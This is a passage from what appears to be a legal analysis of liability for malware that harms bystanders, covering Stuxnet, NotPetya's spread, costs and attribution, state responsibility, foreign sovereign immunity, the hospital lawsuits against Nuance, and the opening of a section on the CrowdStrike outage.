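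The logs prove the worm's route but not what its makers were thinking, and experts who accept the route disagree about the makers' thinking. Symantec thought that the attackers might have considered the collateral infections "a necessity". Kaspersky blamed errors or design flaws and wrote that the attackers "lost control", while Langner called the side effect unanticipated. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, wrote that the worm spread "foreseeably but unintentionally", in a comment that Rozenshtein published in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron* (2012). Brenner's description fits the evidence best, and it would be enough to establish foreseeability in a negligence case.

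The makers probably had some warning that the worm was reaching companies that had nothing to do with uranium. An infected machine with an internet connection sent its name, network and address to a server they controlled, and reported whether it had Siemens software. Yet in May 2010, after the worm had reached the steelmaker's network, new infections began at Behpajooh and Kalaye with a version that spread in almost the same way.

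According to officials Sanger interviewed, Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant, received hedged answers, and ordered the attacks to continue. Halting them would not have recalled the copies already in circulation, but after that meeting the people in charge could no longer claim that further spread was unforeseeable.

### Why nobody sued

Neither the United States nor Israel has accepted responsibility for Stuxnet. When Smithsonian magazine asked about it, the White House said that it did not comment on classified intelligence matters. In November 2012, more than two years after the discovery, Seed Daily's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012) reported that neither government had officially acknowledged the program.

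That month the oil company Chevron became the first US company to say publicly that it had found Stuxnet on its systems. It had discovered the worm after news of it broke in July 2010, and had apparently suffered no damage. Mark Koelmel, a Chevron manager, told the Wall Street Journal that he did not think the US government "even realized how far" the worm had spread, and predicted that the downside would be far worse than anything the operation had achieved. Brenner complained that the press had made Chevron sound like a casualty when the malware did nothing there. Chevron's two years of silence fit a common pattern. Rozenshtein's article says most security experts believe that companies keep the great majority of such incidents to themselves, for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

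No bystander is publicly known to have claimed clean-up costs from either government. Secrecy and the size of the loss would both have been large obstacles to such a claim.

It would have been unusually easy for a company to prove how the worm arrived, because the log on an infected computer listed the machines the worm had passed through. But the logs led back only to the five Iranian organizations, which were victims themselves. To connect the attack to the US or Israeli government, the company would have needed testimony from people who had sworn to keep the program secret. It could not have relied on what unnamed officials told a reporter. Even with a witness, it could sue the US government only where the government had agreed to be sued, and the government could have asked the judge to exclude evidence that would endanger national security. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets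 hacking victims sue, also exempts lawfully authorized work by US intelligence agencies.

Few bystanders had lost enough to sue. If removing the worm cost $200 in staff time per computer, cleaning the 40,000 infected machines outside Iran would have cost $8 million in total. But a firm with ten infected machines would have lost $2,000, which is less than the $5,000 that a civil claim under the act usually requires and much less than a lawyer would charge to bring it. The economic loss rule would also have made a negligence claim difficult. Chevron could have afforded to sue, but it had no damage to claim for.

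Iran suffered the largest loss. It might have invoked the international law that makes states responsible to one another for wrongful acts, but it initially denied that Stuxnet had hit its enrichment plants.

### The leak prosecution

The US government did investigate who had told reporters about the operation. Sanger names General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until August 2011, among the officials who first proposed the weapon to President Bush. FBI agents questioned Cartwright in November 2012 about Sanger's book on the operation, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Retired US general charged with lying in Stuxnet leak case* (2016). He denied giving Sanger classified information or confirming it.

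In October 2016 Cartwright pleaded guilty to making false statements. *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, describes an inquiry that collected tens of thousands of documents and interviewed scores of current and former government employees. It doesn't mention Stuxnet by name. Cartwright faced up to five years in prison, and the plea ended the investigation, as SBS reported in *Former US general pleads guilty in false statements probe* (2016). Obama pardoned him in January 2017, before he was sentenced.

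## NotPetya: how it spread and how governments responded

NotPetya was a destructive worm that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world on June 27, 2017. Unlike Stuxnet, it ran its payload on whatever Windows computers it reached, so bystanders lost far more than the cost of cleaning up. Governments publicly blamed the Russian military within eight months. NotPetya's victims therefore had large losses and a named attacker, both of which Stuxnet's bystanders lacked. Russia denies responsibility and has not compensated the victims.

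### From a tax program to the rest of the world

Businesses in Ukraine use the accounting program M.E.Doc to send tax information to the government, and it regularly checks a server for updates. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020) alleges that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, gained access to the program's code and altered its updates three times between April and June 2017. It alleges that they used this access on June 27, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, to deliver the worm for a little over three hours. The customers had not been careless, because their computers were fetching updates from a supplier they trusted, as security experts advise.

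The worm then looked for other computers on the same network. It could get into them with passwords collected from the machine it was on or by exploiting a flaw in Windows. Microsoft (2017) had released a fix for the flaw in March, but the fix didn't stop the worm from using stolen passwords. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) point out in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the worm could enter an unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them on patched ones. A company that had updated nearly every machine could still lose most of them. In a negligence case, the two sides could dispute whether such a company had been careful enough, since it had updated almost all its computers but missed a few.

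The code that exploited the Windows flaw came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it in April 2017. Richard Clarke had feared that someone would reuse Stuxnet against the United States, and with NotPetya someone did this with a different American tool.

NotPetya's payload encrypted files, left the computer unusable and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the demand was a ruse, because the attackers had no way to restore the files of a victim who paid. Some victims paid in the first few hours.

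Microsoft saw the first infections in Ukraine, on more than 12,500 machines, and then saw infections in 64 other countries. The worm entered multinationals through their Ukrainian offices and spread across their shared company networks. At the drug maker Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds. The victims also included Russian companies, among them the oil producer Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and Home Credit bank, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), an insurance decision by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division.

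The worm also spread between companies. It reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in western Pennsylvania, through a connection to another company's infected network. The group lost the use of systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week.

### What it cost

These were the four largest losses that Crosignani and colleagues found for listed companies in company filings and press reports. The lower figure for Maersk comes from its annual report, as quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*.

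| Company | Business | Reported loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines and vaccines | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and repairs in 2017 |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery, through its subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million | Lost revenue and restoring systems |
| Maersk | Container shipping | $250–300 million | Lost revenue, restoring systems and other exceptional costs |
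| Mondelez | Food | $180 million | $84 million for investigating and restoring networks, the rest mainly lost sales |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because lost sales differ from lost profit and companies counted different things. Estimates of Merck's loss vary widely. In its annual results, Merck put lost sales for 2017 at about $260 million. Prosecutors put the cost to an unnamed US drug maker, presumably Merck, at more than $500 million. Merck's insurance claim exceeded $1.4 billion, according to JD Supra.

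FedEx (2017) told investors three weeks after the attack that it had no cyber or other insurance to cover it, so its shareholders bore the loss. Maersk limited its losses by working manually during the ten days it took to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, so its cargo volume fell by only about 20%.

Many accounts put the total damage at $10 billion. Johansmeyer calls this the official US government estimate, but the White House statement blaming Russia mentions only "billions of dollars" and gives no breakdown. The $10 billion figure became public through Wired magazine in 2018, when Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed it.

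The eight listed companies identified in the New York Fed study reported about $1.8 billion in combined losses, and their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion more. The total, $9.1 billion, is close to the official figure, but this may be a coincidence, because the study leaves out companies in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals, and the White House may not have counted customers' losses.

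Johansmeyer disputes the common claim that NotPetya was the costliest cyberattack in history. He puts the cost of the 2003 worm SoBig and the 2004 worm MyDoom at more than $65 billion each in 2023 dollars, against $11.9 billion for NotPetya. He admits that hardly any of the published estimates explain their methods, so his ranking is weak evidence for or against the claim.

The economic loss rule keeps losses like the customers' $7.3 billion out of negligence cases. Justice Cuéllar saw no natural point at which such losses stop spreading, but after NotPetya they seem to have stopped at the direct customers of the companies that were hit. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on those customers' own customers, or on the suppliers of the companies that were hit. The harm fell mostly on customers with few alternative suppliers. These findings slightly weaken the fear of endless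 claims, but the customers' losses were still four times as large as those of the companies that were hit.

### Intended, foreseen or accidental

The governments and researchers who blame Russia agree that Ukraine was the main target. They are less clear about whether the attackers wanted to damage companies elsewhere.

Several facts suggest that the attackers did not plan a worldwide outbreak. They got in through a program for filing Ukrainian taxes and struck on the eve of a Ukrainian holiday. The worm searched for new victims only on networks it had already entered, whereas WannaCry, released the month before, had also searched the wider internet. It also damaged Russia's largest oil producer, which a Russian agency is unlikely to have wanted. Crosignani and colleagues write that the attack spread "inadvertently" beyond its target, but their study is about economic effects and presents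 no evidence about the attackers' plans.

On the other hand, the attackers had good reason to expect damage abroad. Every organization that does business in Ukraine has an identification number. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that an altered update collected these numbers from M.E.Doc users, and that the officers sometimes looked up which organizations had downloaded one. These searches would have turned up the Ukrainian branches of multinationals. The indictment does not date the searches, and it describes the officers' own server receiving the numbers only on the day of the attack. If the officers searched before the attack, they knew that foreign companies were exposed.

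They could also have limited the attack to Ukrainian ministries and banks, because their access let them send commands to infected computers. Instead, they sent the worm to computers that requested an update during those three hours. Stuxnet's makers, who also wanted to hurt one country, made their payload check for a specific set of equipment before it did anything. The indictment describes a check for antivirus programs in NotPetya, but none for whose computer it was on.

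According to the indictment, the worm reached Heritage Valley in Pennsylvania at 7:23 a.m. local time (2:23 p.m. in Moscow), and the officers' server kept delivering it until 3:31 p.m. Moscow time. The officers may not have known about this one hospital group, but they went on infecting new computers for more than an hour after the worm had reached the United States.

Prosecutors also allege that some of the officers celebrated after releasing the worm. They could have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine before they knew about the damage elsewhere, so this is limited evidence that they intended both. Another theory is that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. The choice of a tax program fits this theory, because foreign companies that paid Ukrainian taxes were exposed, but it fits equally well if the attackers did not care whether those companies were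 hit.

Indifference best explains this evidence. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and prosecutors allege in the indictment that the officers acted for Russia's benefit "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties". The public still does not know what orders the officers had, whether they tested how far the worm would travel, or who approved its release. Prosecutors have not proved their account at trial, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

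### Attribution, sanctions and an indictment

According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, the CIA in January 2018 attributed NotPetya to hackers connected with the GRU. Britain and then the United States publicly blamed Russia in mid-February, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand made similar statements. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied the accusation and noted that the worm had also infected Russian computers.

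The statements officially identified the attacker but gave victims no money and little evidence. The White House's four-sentence statement promised "international consequences" without mentioning compensation or any legal rule that Russia had broken. A court would not have to accept the attribution. In Merck's case against its insurers, the parties still disputed who was behind the attack, and the trial judge decided the case without resolving that dispute. Attribution could even harm insured victims, because it gave insurers a reason to call the attack an act of war.

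In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU and several of its officials, citing NotPetya among other attacks. The GRU had been under US sanctions since December 2016. The European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020. It froze any EU assets of the GRU unit it held responsible for NotPetya and barred people and companies in the EU from sending the unit money.

Freezing an asset stops the owner from using it but does not give it to anyone else. A frozen GRU bank account in Paris would still have belonged to the GRU, and Maersk would have had no claim to it. Sanctions can make future attacks harder, but they did not stop this unit. US prosecutors allege that it defaced about 15,000 websites in Georgia in October 2019, more than a year and a half after the American sanctions.

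In October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers, each on the same seven counts, which included conspiracy, wire fraud and damaging protected computers. Prosecutors accused four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of NotPetya. Prosecutors put the losses of Heritage Valley, FedEx and the drug maker at nearly $1 billion in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020).

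The charge of damaging computers is the most serious of the three computer-damage offenses and the only one that requires intent. The officers may not have intended to damage computers in Pennsylvania, but the law also protects foreign computers whose use affects American commerce. Prosecutors could therefore argue that intending to destroy a bank's computers in Kyiv was enough.

A federal judge who sentences someone for a property crime must usually order the offender to repay the victims, so an indictment can lead to compensation if it ends in a conviction. But all six officers lived in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing citizens, and American courts do not normally begin a trial without the defendant present. Even if one of them were arrested abroad, a military officer's savings would not cover a $400 million loss. In 2022 the State Department offered up to $10 million for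 information about the six, but that money would go to informants, as Microsoft's reward did in the Sasser case.

The indictment was useful to victims mainly for its details of how the worm got into M.E.Doc, when the officers released it and how it reached a hospital in Pennsylvania. A company suing someone other than Russia could use such details to argue about who might have stopped the worm.

### What a state owes for its officers' acts

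The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as a statement of existing law. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of state organs, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, counts as the state's own, so if the GRU released NotPetya, the release is attributable to Russia.

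Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the actions of an organ or official acting in that capacity, even if the official exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions. An international commission applied the same principle in the *Caire* case in 1929. Mexican officers had demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico, and shot him when he could not pay. The commission held Mexico responsible because, although nobody had authorized their actions, the men had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them.

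The rule is stricter than the one for employers, who may not be liable for a delivery driver who abandons his route for his own purposes. If GRU commanders had ordered an attack on Ukrainian banks only, and the programmers had disobeyed by writing a worm that could spread anywhere, Russia could not escape responsibility by blaming the programmers.

Article 7 concerns people and bodies that exceed their instructions, not programs, so it does not fully answer the case in which the officers followed their orders but the worm spread further than anyone expected. Russia would still be responsible for releasing the worm. Whether it was also responsible for the damage in Denmark or the United States would depend on whether that damage was too remote from the release, and on the obligation in question, because some rules of international law require intent or a lack of care and others do not. An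 AI agent that a government agency uses raises the same problem, since it is probably neither an official nor an organ of the state.

A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation for the injury, which can include compensation for lost profits. In principle, this is more generous to victims than the economic loss rule. FedEx's lost revenue could qualify, and the dispute would be over more remote losses, such as those of Maersk's customers.

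Getting a claim heard is difficult. Under these rules, a company normally cannot bring one. Its government has to take up the claim, and may drop it for diplomatic reasons. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and Russia has not given general consent. None of the governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya appears to have demanded compensation. The international register of damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, covers only losses since February 24, 2022, so it excludes the losses NotPetya caused in 2017.

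States sometimes pay for damage their technology causes abroad. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Canada knew whose satellite it was, and it relied partly on a treaty that makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not the state was careless. No comparable treaty covers malware, so a state with a claim over NotPetya would have to show that Russia had broken some other rule of international law.

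### Sovereignty and indiscriminate attacks

One candidate is sovereignty, a state's right to control what happens on its own territory. Lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule that a cyberattack can break. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, treats it as one, so a state must not cause damage on another's territory without its consent. France adopted a similar position in 2019.

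On the other view, sovereignty is only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the bans on using force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued for this view in a speech in May 2018. Three months earlier, the British government had accused Russia of showing disregard for Ukraine's sovereignty with NotPetya. If Wright was correct, that complaint was political rather than legal. The ban on intervention is hard to apply to the damage to bystanders because it covers only coercive acts, and shutting down a Danish shipping company did not force Denmark to do anything.

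Even those who accept a rule of sovereignty disagree about how much damage violates it. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that physical damage is enough, as is a loss of function that requires replacing physical parts, but they could not agree on which lesser effects count. In Maersk's case, Fortune reported that the company had spent up to $300 million "replacing" tens of thousands of PCs and servers, while Crosignani and colleagues write that it reinstalled them. If the machines needed only new software, the case for a breach is weaker, though the practical effect on Maersk was much the same. A sensible rule would instead depend on how badly the attack disrupted the victim and for how long.

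The other candidate is the ban on indiscriminate attacks in the laws of war. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A worm that destroys the files of banks, newspapers and hospitals seems an obvious example, but a court would have to accept two further propositions to apply the ban.

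The first requirement is that NotPetya was part of an armed conflict. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was involved in the fighting in eastern Ukraine, though it denied its forces were taking part. A cyberattack by the Russian military on Ukraine could reasonably count as part of that conflict. The connection is weaker for the damage to companies in countries at peace with Russia.

The second condition is that NotPetya was an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence. Some states and experts say this requires physical damage or injury. Others, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, say disabling a computer can be enough. The New Jersey appellate court noted that NotPetya had damaged property, but that there was no evidence it had killed or injured anyone. Johansmeyer argues that it was not violent enough to be an act of war.

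In a brief supporting Merck, four specialists in international law, Chimène Keitner, Rebecca Crootof, David Sloss and Mary Ellen O'Connell, argued that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant the use of armed force between rival states. They added that the US government had been careful not to stretch those terms to cover malicious cyber activity. Their argument helped Merck, a NotPetya victim, against its insurers, but it would make it harder for a government to accuse Russia of an indiscriminate attack, because the government would first have to explain why the laws of war applied.

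Breach of sovereignty is the stronger of the two theories for the victims outside Ukraine, because it does not depend on a war. Its weakness is that the United States and Britain, which had the most reason to make the accusation, were reluctant to endorse the rule. Both run their own cyber operations, and a broad rule against causing damage on foreign computers would restrict those too.

### Suing Russia in an American court

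A company that cannot persuade its government to bring a claim might try to sue Russia directly. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from lawsuits unless one of its exceptions applies. The most promising exception for a hacking victim covers claims for money when a wrongful act by a foreign state or its officials causes personal injury, death, or property damage or loss "occurring in the United States."

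The Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess* (1989), which also involved a bystander to a war. In 1982, during the Falklands War between Argentina and Britain, Argentine aircraft bombed a neutral oil tanker in the South Atlantic. The ship's owner and the company that had chartered it sued Argentina in New York. The Court held that the exception covered only wrongs within US territory, so Argentina was immune.

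That left open what should happen when a foreign state acts abroad and the harm occurs in the United States. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., addressed this question in a hacking case, *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017). The plaintiff, who used the pseudonym Kidane, was an American citizen born in Ethiopia and living in Maryland. He alleged that Ethiopia had used an email attachment to infect his computer with spyware that recorded his internet calls and monitored his family's use of it.

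Kidane argued that the wrong had happened in Maryland, where the spyware had copied his communications. The court held that the exception applies only if the entire wrong occurs in the United States, and that part of this one had happened abroad, where Ethiopia had formed its plan and sent out the spyware. It dismissed the case without deciding whether his allegations were true.

NotPetya's victims would have an even harder time under this rule. According to the indictment, the officers worked for a unit based near Moscow, tampered with Ukrainian software and delivered the worm from a server in France. The worm reached Heritage Valley only after infecting another company. The damage occurred in Pennsylvania, but almost everything the officers did to cause it happened outside the United States.

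The rule is open to criticism. The statute can be read to require only that the injury occur in the United States, as Heritage Valley's did. The rule also favors attackers who work remotely. In 1976 agents of Chile's military government killed the exiled diplomat Orlando Letelier and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb in Washington, and a federal court allowed their families to sue Chile. If GRU officers had traveled to Pennsylvania and destroyed the hospitals' servers by hand, Heritage Valley could have relied on the Letelier case. Because they did the same sort of damage from Moscow, Russia keeps its immunity. The best defense of the rule is that it keeps judges out of disputes between governments and protects the United States from similar lawsuits over its own operations abroad.

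The other exceptions fit NotPetya poorly. One covers a foreign state's commercial activities, but releasing a military worm is not commercial. Another covers only countries that the US government has formally designated as state sponsors of terrorism, and Russia was not one of them. A newer exception covers international terrorism on US soil, even if some of the wrongful conduct happened abroad. However, it requires physical injury to a person or property, and a Pennsylvania hospital would also have to persuade a court that a military cyberattack on Ukraine counted as international terrorism in the United States.

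A victim could instead sue the officers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The officers might claim immunity because they acted on the state's behalf, and they would have little reason to appear in court or pay a judgment.

Winning a lawsuit against a state does not guarantee payment either. The Letelier and Moffitt families won about $5 million from Chile in 1980, but another court refused to let them seize the assets of Chile's national airline to collect it. They received compensation only after Chile returned to democracy and its new government negotiated with the United States. An international commission set the amount at about $2.6 million in 1992, sixteen years after the bombing.

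## Hospitals against Nuance: suing the company the malware came through

Because Russia was immune from suit, NotPetya's victims had to look for someone else to sue. Two American hospital groups sued Nuance Communications, a Massachusetts company that sold dictation software to doctors and had a network connection to each group. Nuance was also a victim of the worm, and the New York Fed study put its losses at about $92 million. Both groups argued that Nuance had been careless with its network and should pay for the damage the worm did after passing through it.

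The federal courts reached opposite results. In March 2020, Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia survived a motion to dismiss its lawsuit. Heritage Valley, the group in western Pennsylvania, lost on the same kind of motion in August. The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the West Virginia judge mostly postponed questions that the Pennsylvania judge answered.

### Tracing the worm to Nuance

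Heritage Valley had unusually good evidence of how the worm arrived. In *Heritage Valley Health System, Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, Judge Colville (2020) sets out its allegations, which he had to accept as true at that stage. A log from an infected hospital computer listed the stolen accounts in the order the worm had used them. The earliest belonged to an outside network linked to Nuance, and the next few to Nuance itself, including those of staff in India and Massachusetts. Heritage Valley's own accounts appeared only after these. Firewall records also showed the worm's traffic coming in over Nuance's connection.

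It was harder to say what Nuance had done wrong. According to the complaint, a Nuance executive received a text about an abnormal incident at around 7 a.m. and a more worrying one ten minutes later. The worm reached Heritage Valley at 7:23. Nuance took some customers' software offline that morning, but with about twenty minutes' warning, it had a decent excuse for not disconnecting everyone in time.

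The complaint therefore concentrated on the years before the attack. Nuance had made more than fifty acquisitions since 2006 and had more than 150 subsidiaries. Heritage Valley alleged that Nuance had spent money on growth and too little on properly separating the networks it bought. As a result, a worm that came in through a business partner in Ukraine could reach 14,800 of Nuance's servers and then a hospital group in Pennsylvania.

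### Heritage Valley: a duty found only in the contract

The connection dated from a contract that Heritage Valley signed in 2003 with Dictaphone, a company Nuance bought three years later. Heritage Valley had paid more than $3.1 million for the product, but it did not sue for breach of that contract, apparently because of its terms. Dictaphone had guaranteed for only 90 days that its programs were free of viruses. The contract limited Dictaphone's liability to redoing defective work or replacing defective parts, and made the customer responsible for protecting its own network. The maintenance plan excluded damage from hackers and acts of war.

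Heritage Valley sued for negligence instead. As alternatives, it claimed breach of an implied contract (an agreement that a court infers from the parties' behavior) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit without paying for it).

Colville rejected the negligence claim under a doctrine called the gist of the action, which stops plaintiffs from relabeling a breach of contract as negligence. The test is where the duty that was breached comes from. A decorator who paints a room the wrong color has broken a promise to the customer, who can sue for breach of contract, but if he drops a ladder on a visitor, he has broken a duty he owes to everyone. Colville concluded that Nuance had to provide a secure connection only because of the 2003 contract, without which it and the plaintiff would have had no dealings.

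Heritage Valley relied on *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about the theft of employees' data from a Pennsylvania hospital system. The state's supreme court held that an employer who collects and stores such data must take reasonable care of it, whatever any contract provides. It also held that the economic loss rule does not block a negligence claim if the duty exists independently of a contract. That makes Pennsylvania a fairly good state for hacking victims whose losses are purely financial, but Heritage Valley still had to show an independent duty. Colville found none, reasoning that the employees in *Dittman* had to hand over their data to get a job, while Heritage Valley had a contract that expressly provided for a secure connection.

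This distinction is open to criticism because Heritage Valley was complaining more about something destructive that Nuance had let out of its own network than about a poor product. A landowner who carelessly lets a fire spread to the house next door is liable to the neighbor, even if the neighbor also rents a garage from him. But Heritage Valley made this argument harder by describing Nuance's wrongful act in its complaint as a business strategy. Colville replied that a supposed duty to make "good business decisions" could not support the claim.

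An allegation about particular unpatched machines would have been stronger, but an outsider seldom knows about such machines before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Heritage Valley's case ended before it could use discovery to identify any.

The alternative claims failed too. Colville found too few facts to support an implied contract, and Pennsylvania law does not allow an unjust enrichment claim where a written contract governs the relationship. Nuance had argued that it was not a party to the 2003 contract, yet the contract helped defeat every claim against the company. Colville dismissed the case with prejudice, so Heritage Valley could not file an amended complaint. In 2024 Heritage Valley paid $950,000 to settle a federal investigation into its data security that began after the attack.

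### Princeton: a claim for destroyed computers

Princeton's contract was newer and was with Nuance itself. According to the West Virginia Record's *Hospital sues software company following malware attack*, the hospital signed it in December 2016 and alleged that Nuance had promised to protect it from security threats. Princeton sued for breach of contract as well as negligence. It sought about $6.8 million, the part of its loss its insurers had not covered.

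In *Princeton Community Hospital Association, Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (2020), Judge David Faber of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia let the case continue. He applied a West Virginia rule from a case about a motel that lost business after a truck damaged a nearby bridge. Under that rule, a business that loses money because of another's negligence cannot recover unless it also suffered physical harm to a person or property, or had a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. Princeton alleged that the worm had "destroyed" its computers, so Faber could not yet conclude that the loss was purely financial. He also thought that a special relationship might exist.

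The word "destroyed" therefore mattered, because a hospital that describes the same event as a week of lost income is much more likely to lose on a motion to dismiss. But Princeton would eventually have had to prove the damage, and Nuance could have raised the rule again if technicians had made the computers usable by reinstalling their software.

Nuance also relied on the gist of the action doctrine. Princeton answered that Nuance's duty came from HIPAA, the federal law that protects health records, and not just from the contract. Faber doubted that the negligence claim would survive a later motion to decide the case on the evidence without a trial. He let it proceed only because he thought it was too early to rule, so his view on this point was close to Colville's. Princeton's advantage was its contract claim, which did not require a duty to the world at large but did allow Nuance to invoke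 the contract's limits.

### A cap at one year's fees

The contract excluded liability for lost profits, lost revenue and the loss of use of software or data. It capped any other liability for each year at the amount Princeton had paid Nuance that year. Both limits applied to negligence as well as breach of contract.

Princeton's fees are not public, but Heritage Valley paid Dictaphone an average of roughly $200,000 a year. If Princeton paid about the same, the cap would have covered 3% of its claim.

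Both limits had an exception for "tangible property damage" that Nuance caused by negligence "in providing services at Company locations", meaning the hospital's premises. Faber held that computers are tangible property and that Princeton had alleged damage to the computers themselves. He cited two insurance cases, but in one of them, *America Online v. St. Paul* (2003), he quoted the dissent, and the majority had held that software and data were not tangible property. He also did not discuss the phrase "at Company locations", although the worm had come in over a network connection. The exception kept the case going, but it might not have held up at trial.

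Princeton also relied on an annex on health data, in which Nuance had promised to reimburse the hospital for losses resulting directly from a security incident or from a negligent breach of the annex. Nuance replied that this covered only claims by outsiders, such as patients. Faber thought it could arguably cover the hospital's own losses as well. But the promise was "subject to the provisions of the Agreement", so the cap may still have applied. Faber declined to decide that question and told Nuance it could raise it again later.

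Nuance's last contract defense was the force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. The clause listed war, terrorism and governmental acts, and Nuance argued that NotPetya clearly qualified. Faber assumed for the sake of argument that it did, but the clause excused only "nonperformance", and he was not sure that Nuance's conduct counted as that.

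This was a good objection. If the worm had only shut down Nuance's servers, so that doctors in Princeton could not dictate their notes, Nuance would have failed to perform and the clause would have fitted well. But Princeton's complaint was that Nuance's system had infected its own. Nuance could reply that it had promised to keep the hospital safe and that the attack had made this impossible. It would then have to show that no reasonable precaution would have worked, which is much the same as showing that it had not been negligent. Colville was more sympathetic, remarking in a footnote that a Russian government attack on so many organizations was "arguably beyond Nuance's reasonable control", though his decision did not rest on this.

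There is no public sign of how Princeton's case ended. Law360's page tracking the case, *Princeton Community Hospital Association Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2019), lists only a report of Faber's ruling. A private settlement is plausible, because defendants who fail to get a case dismissed often pay to avoid discovery and a trial, but this is a guess.

### Why it is hard to prove fault for passing malware on

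Nuance could have argued that the attackers' crime was a superseding cause, since it came between Nuance's conduct and the hospitals' losses. Neither judge decided this, and it may be a plaintiff's smallest obstacle. NotPetya came shortly after WannaCry and exploited the same Windows flaw, as The HIPAA Journal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Heritage Valley Health System NotPetya Lawsuit Against Nuance Communications* points out. Heritage Valley also listed years of earlier cyberattacks on Ukraine. As with the unlocked bulldozer, a plaintiff would probably need to show only that a careful company would have expected somebody to misuse the opening Nuance left, even if it would not have foreseen an operation by Russian military intelligence.

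A bigger obstacle is that Nuance was also a victim. NotPetya could take over even fully updated computers, so an infection does not prove carelessness. Nuance could add that it had every reason to be careful, with $92 million of its own at stake. That incentive may still have been too weak, because a company deciding how much to spend on security may count only its own losses. Suppose a $5 million upgrade would prevent an expected $3 million of damage to the company and $4 million to its customers. The upgrade is worth buying overall because it prevents $7 million of expected damage, but the company expects to save $2 million by going without it. Negligence law is supposed to correct this, but it can do so only if plaintiffs get far enough to see the defendant's records.

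The plaintiff may also have been careless. A worm that takes over most of a hospital's computers has usually exploited weaknesses in its security too, and courts in most states reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault.

Contracts create the hardest problem. A customer has a relationship with the company that passed on the malware, but a court may hold that their contract defines it and limits what the customer can recover. A stranger hasn't agreed to those limits, but the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. Few plaintiffs therefore have a good negligence case. The same problem would arise if an AI agent spread from a customer's systems to someone else's. The customer would have to overcome its contract with the developer, and the outsider would have to show more than financial loss.

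### The tax program, Microsoft and the NSA

No court is publicly known to have held anyone else in the chain liable for NotPetya. Ukrainian police seized servers from the company behind M.E.Doc in July 2017, and a police chief said the company had ignored warnings about its security and could face charges. No conviction appears to have followed.

Microsoft's license terms limit its liability, and the company had released a fix for the flaw three months before the attack. A customer who had not installed the fix would have had a weak case against Microsoft.

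A negligence claim against the National Security Agency, the source of the leaked code, would face the US government's immunity from lawsuits. Congress has kept that immunity for policy judgments and for injuries abroad. The agency's decision to keep the flaw secret for intelligence purposes would almost certainly count as a policy judgment. Carelessness in storing the code is a better basis for a claim, but a plaintiff would need classified evidence to prove it.

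### CrowdStrike: an outage with no attacker

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers against attacks. The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to the complaint Delta Air Lines (2024) filed that October in a Georgia state court. Because CrowdStrike could not blame a criminal and nobody doubted where the fault had started, the case comes close to isolating the effect of the contract.

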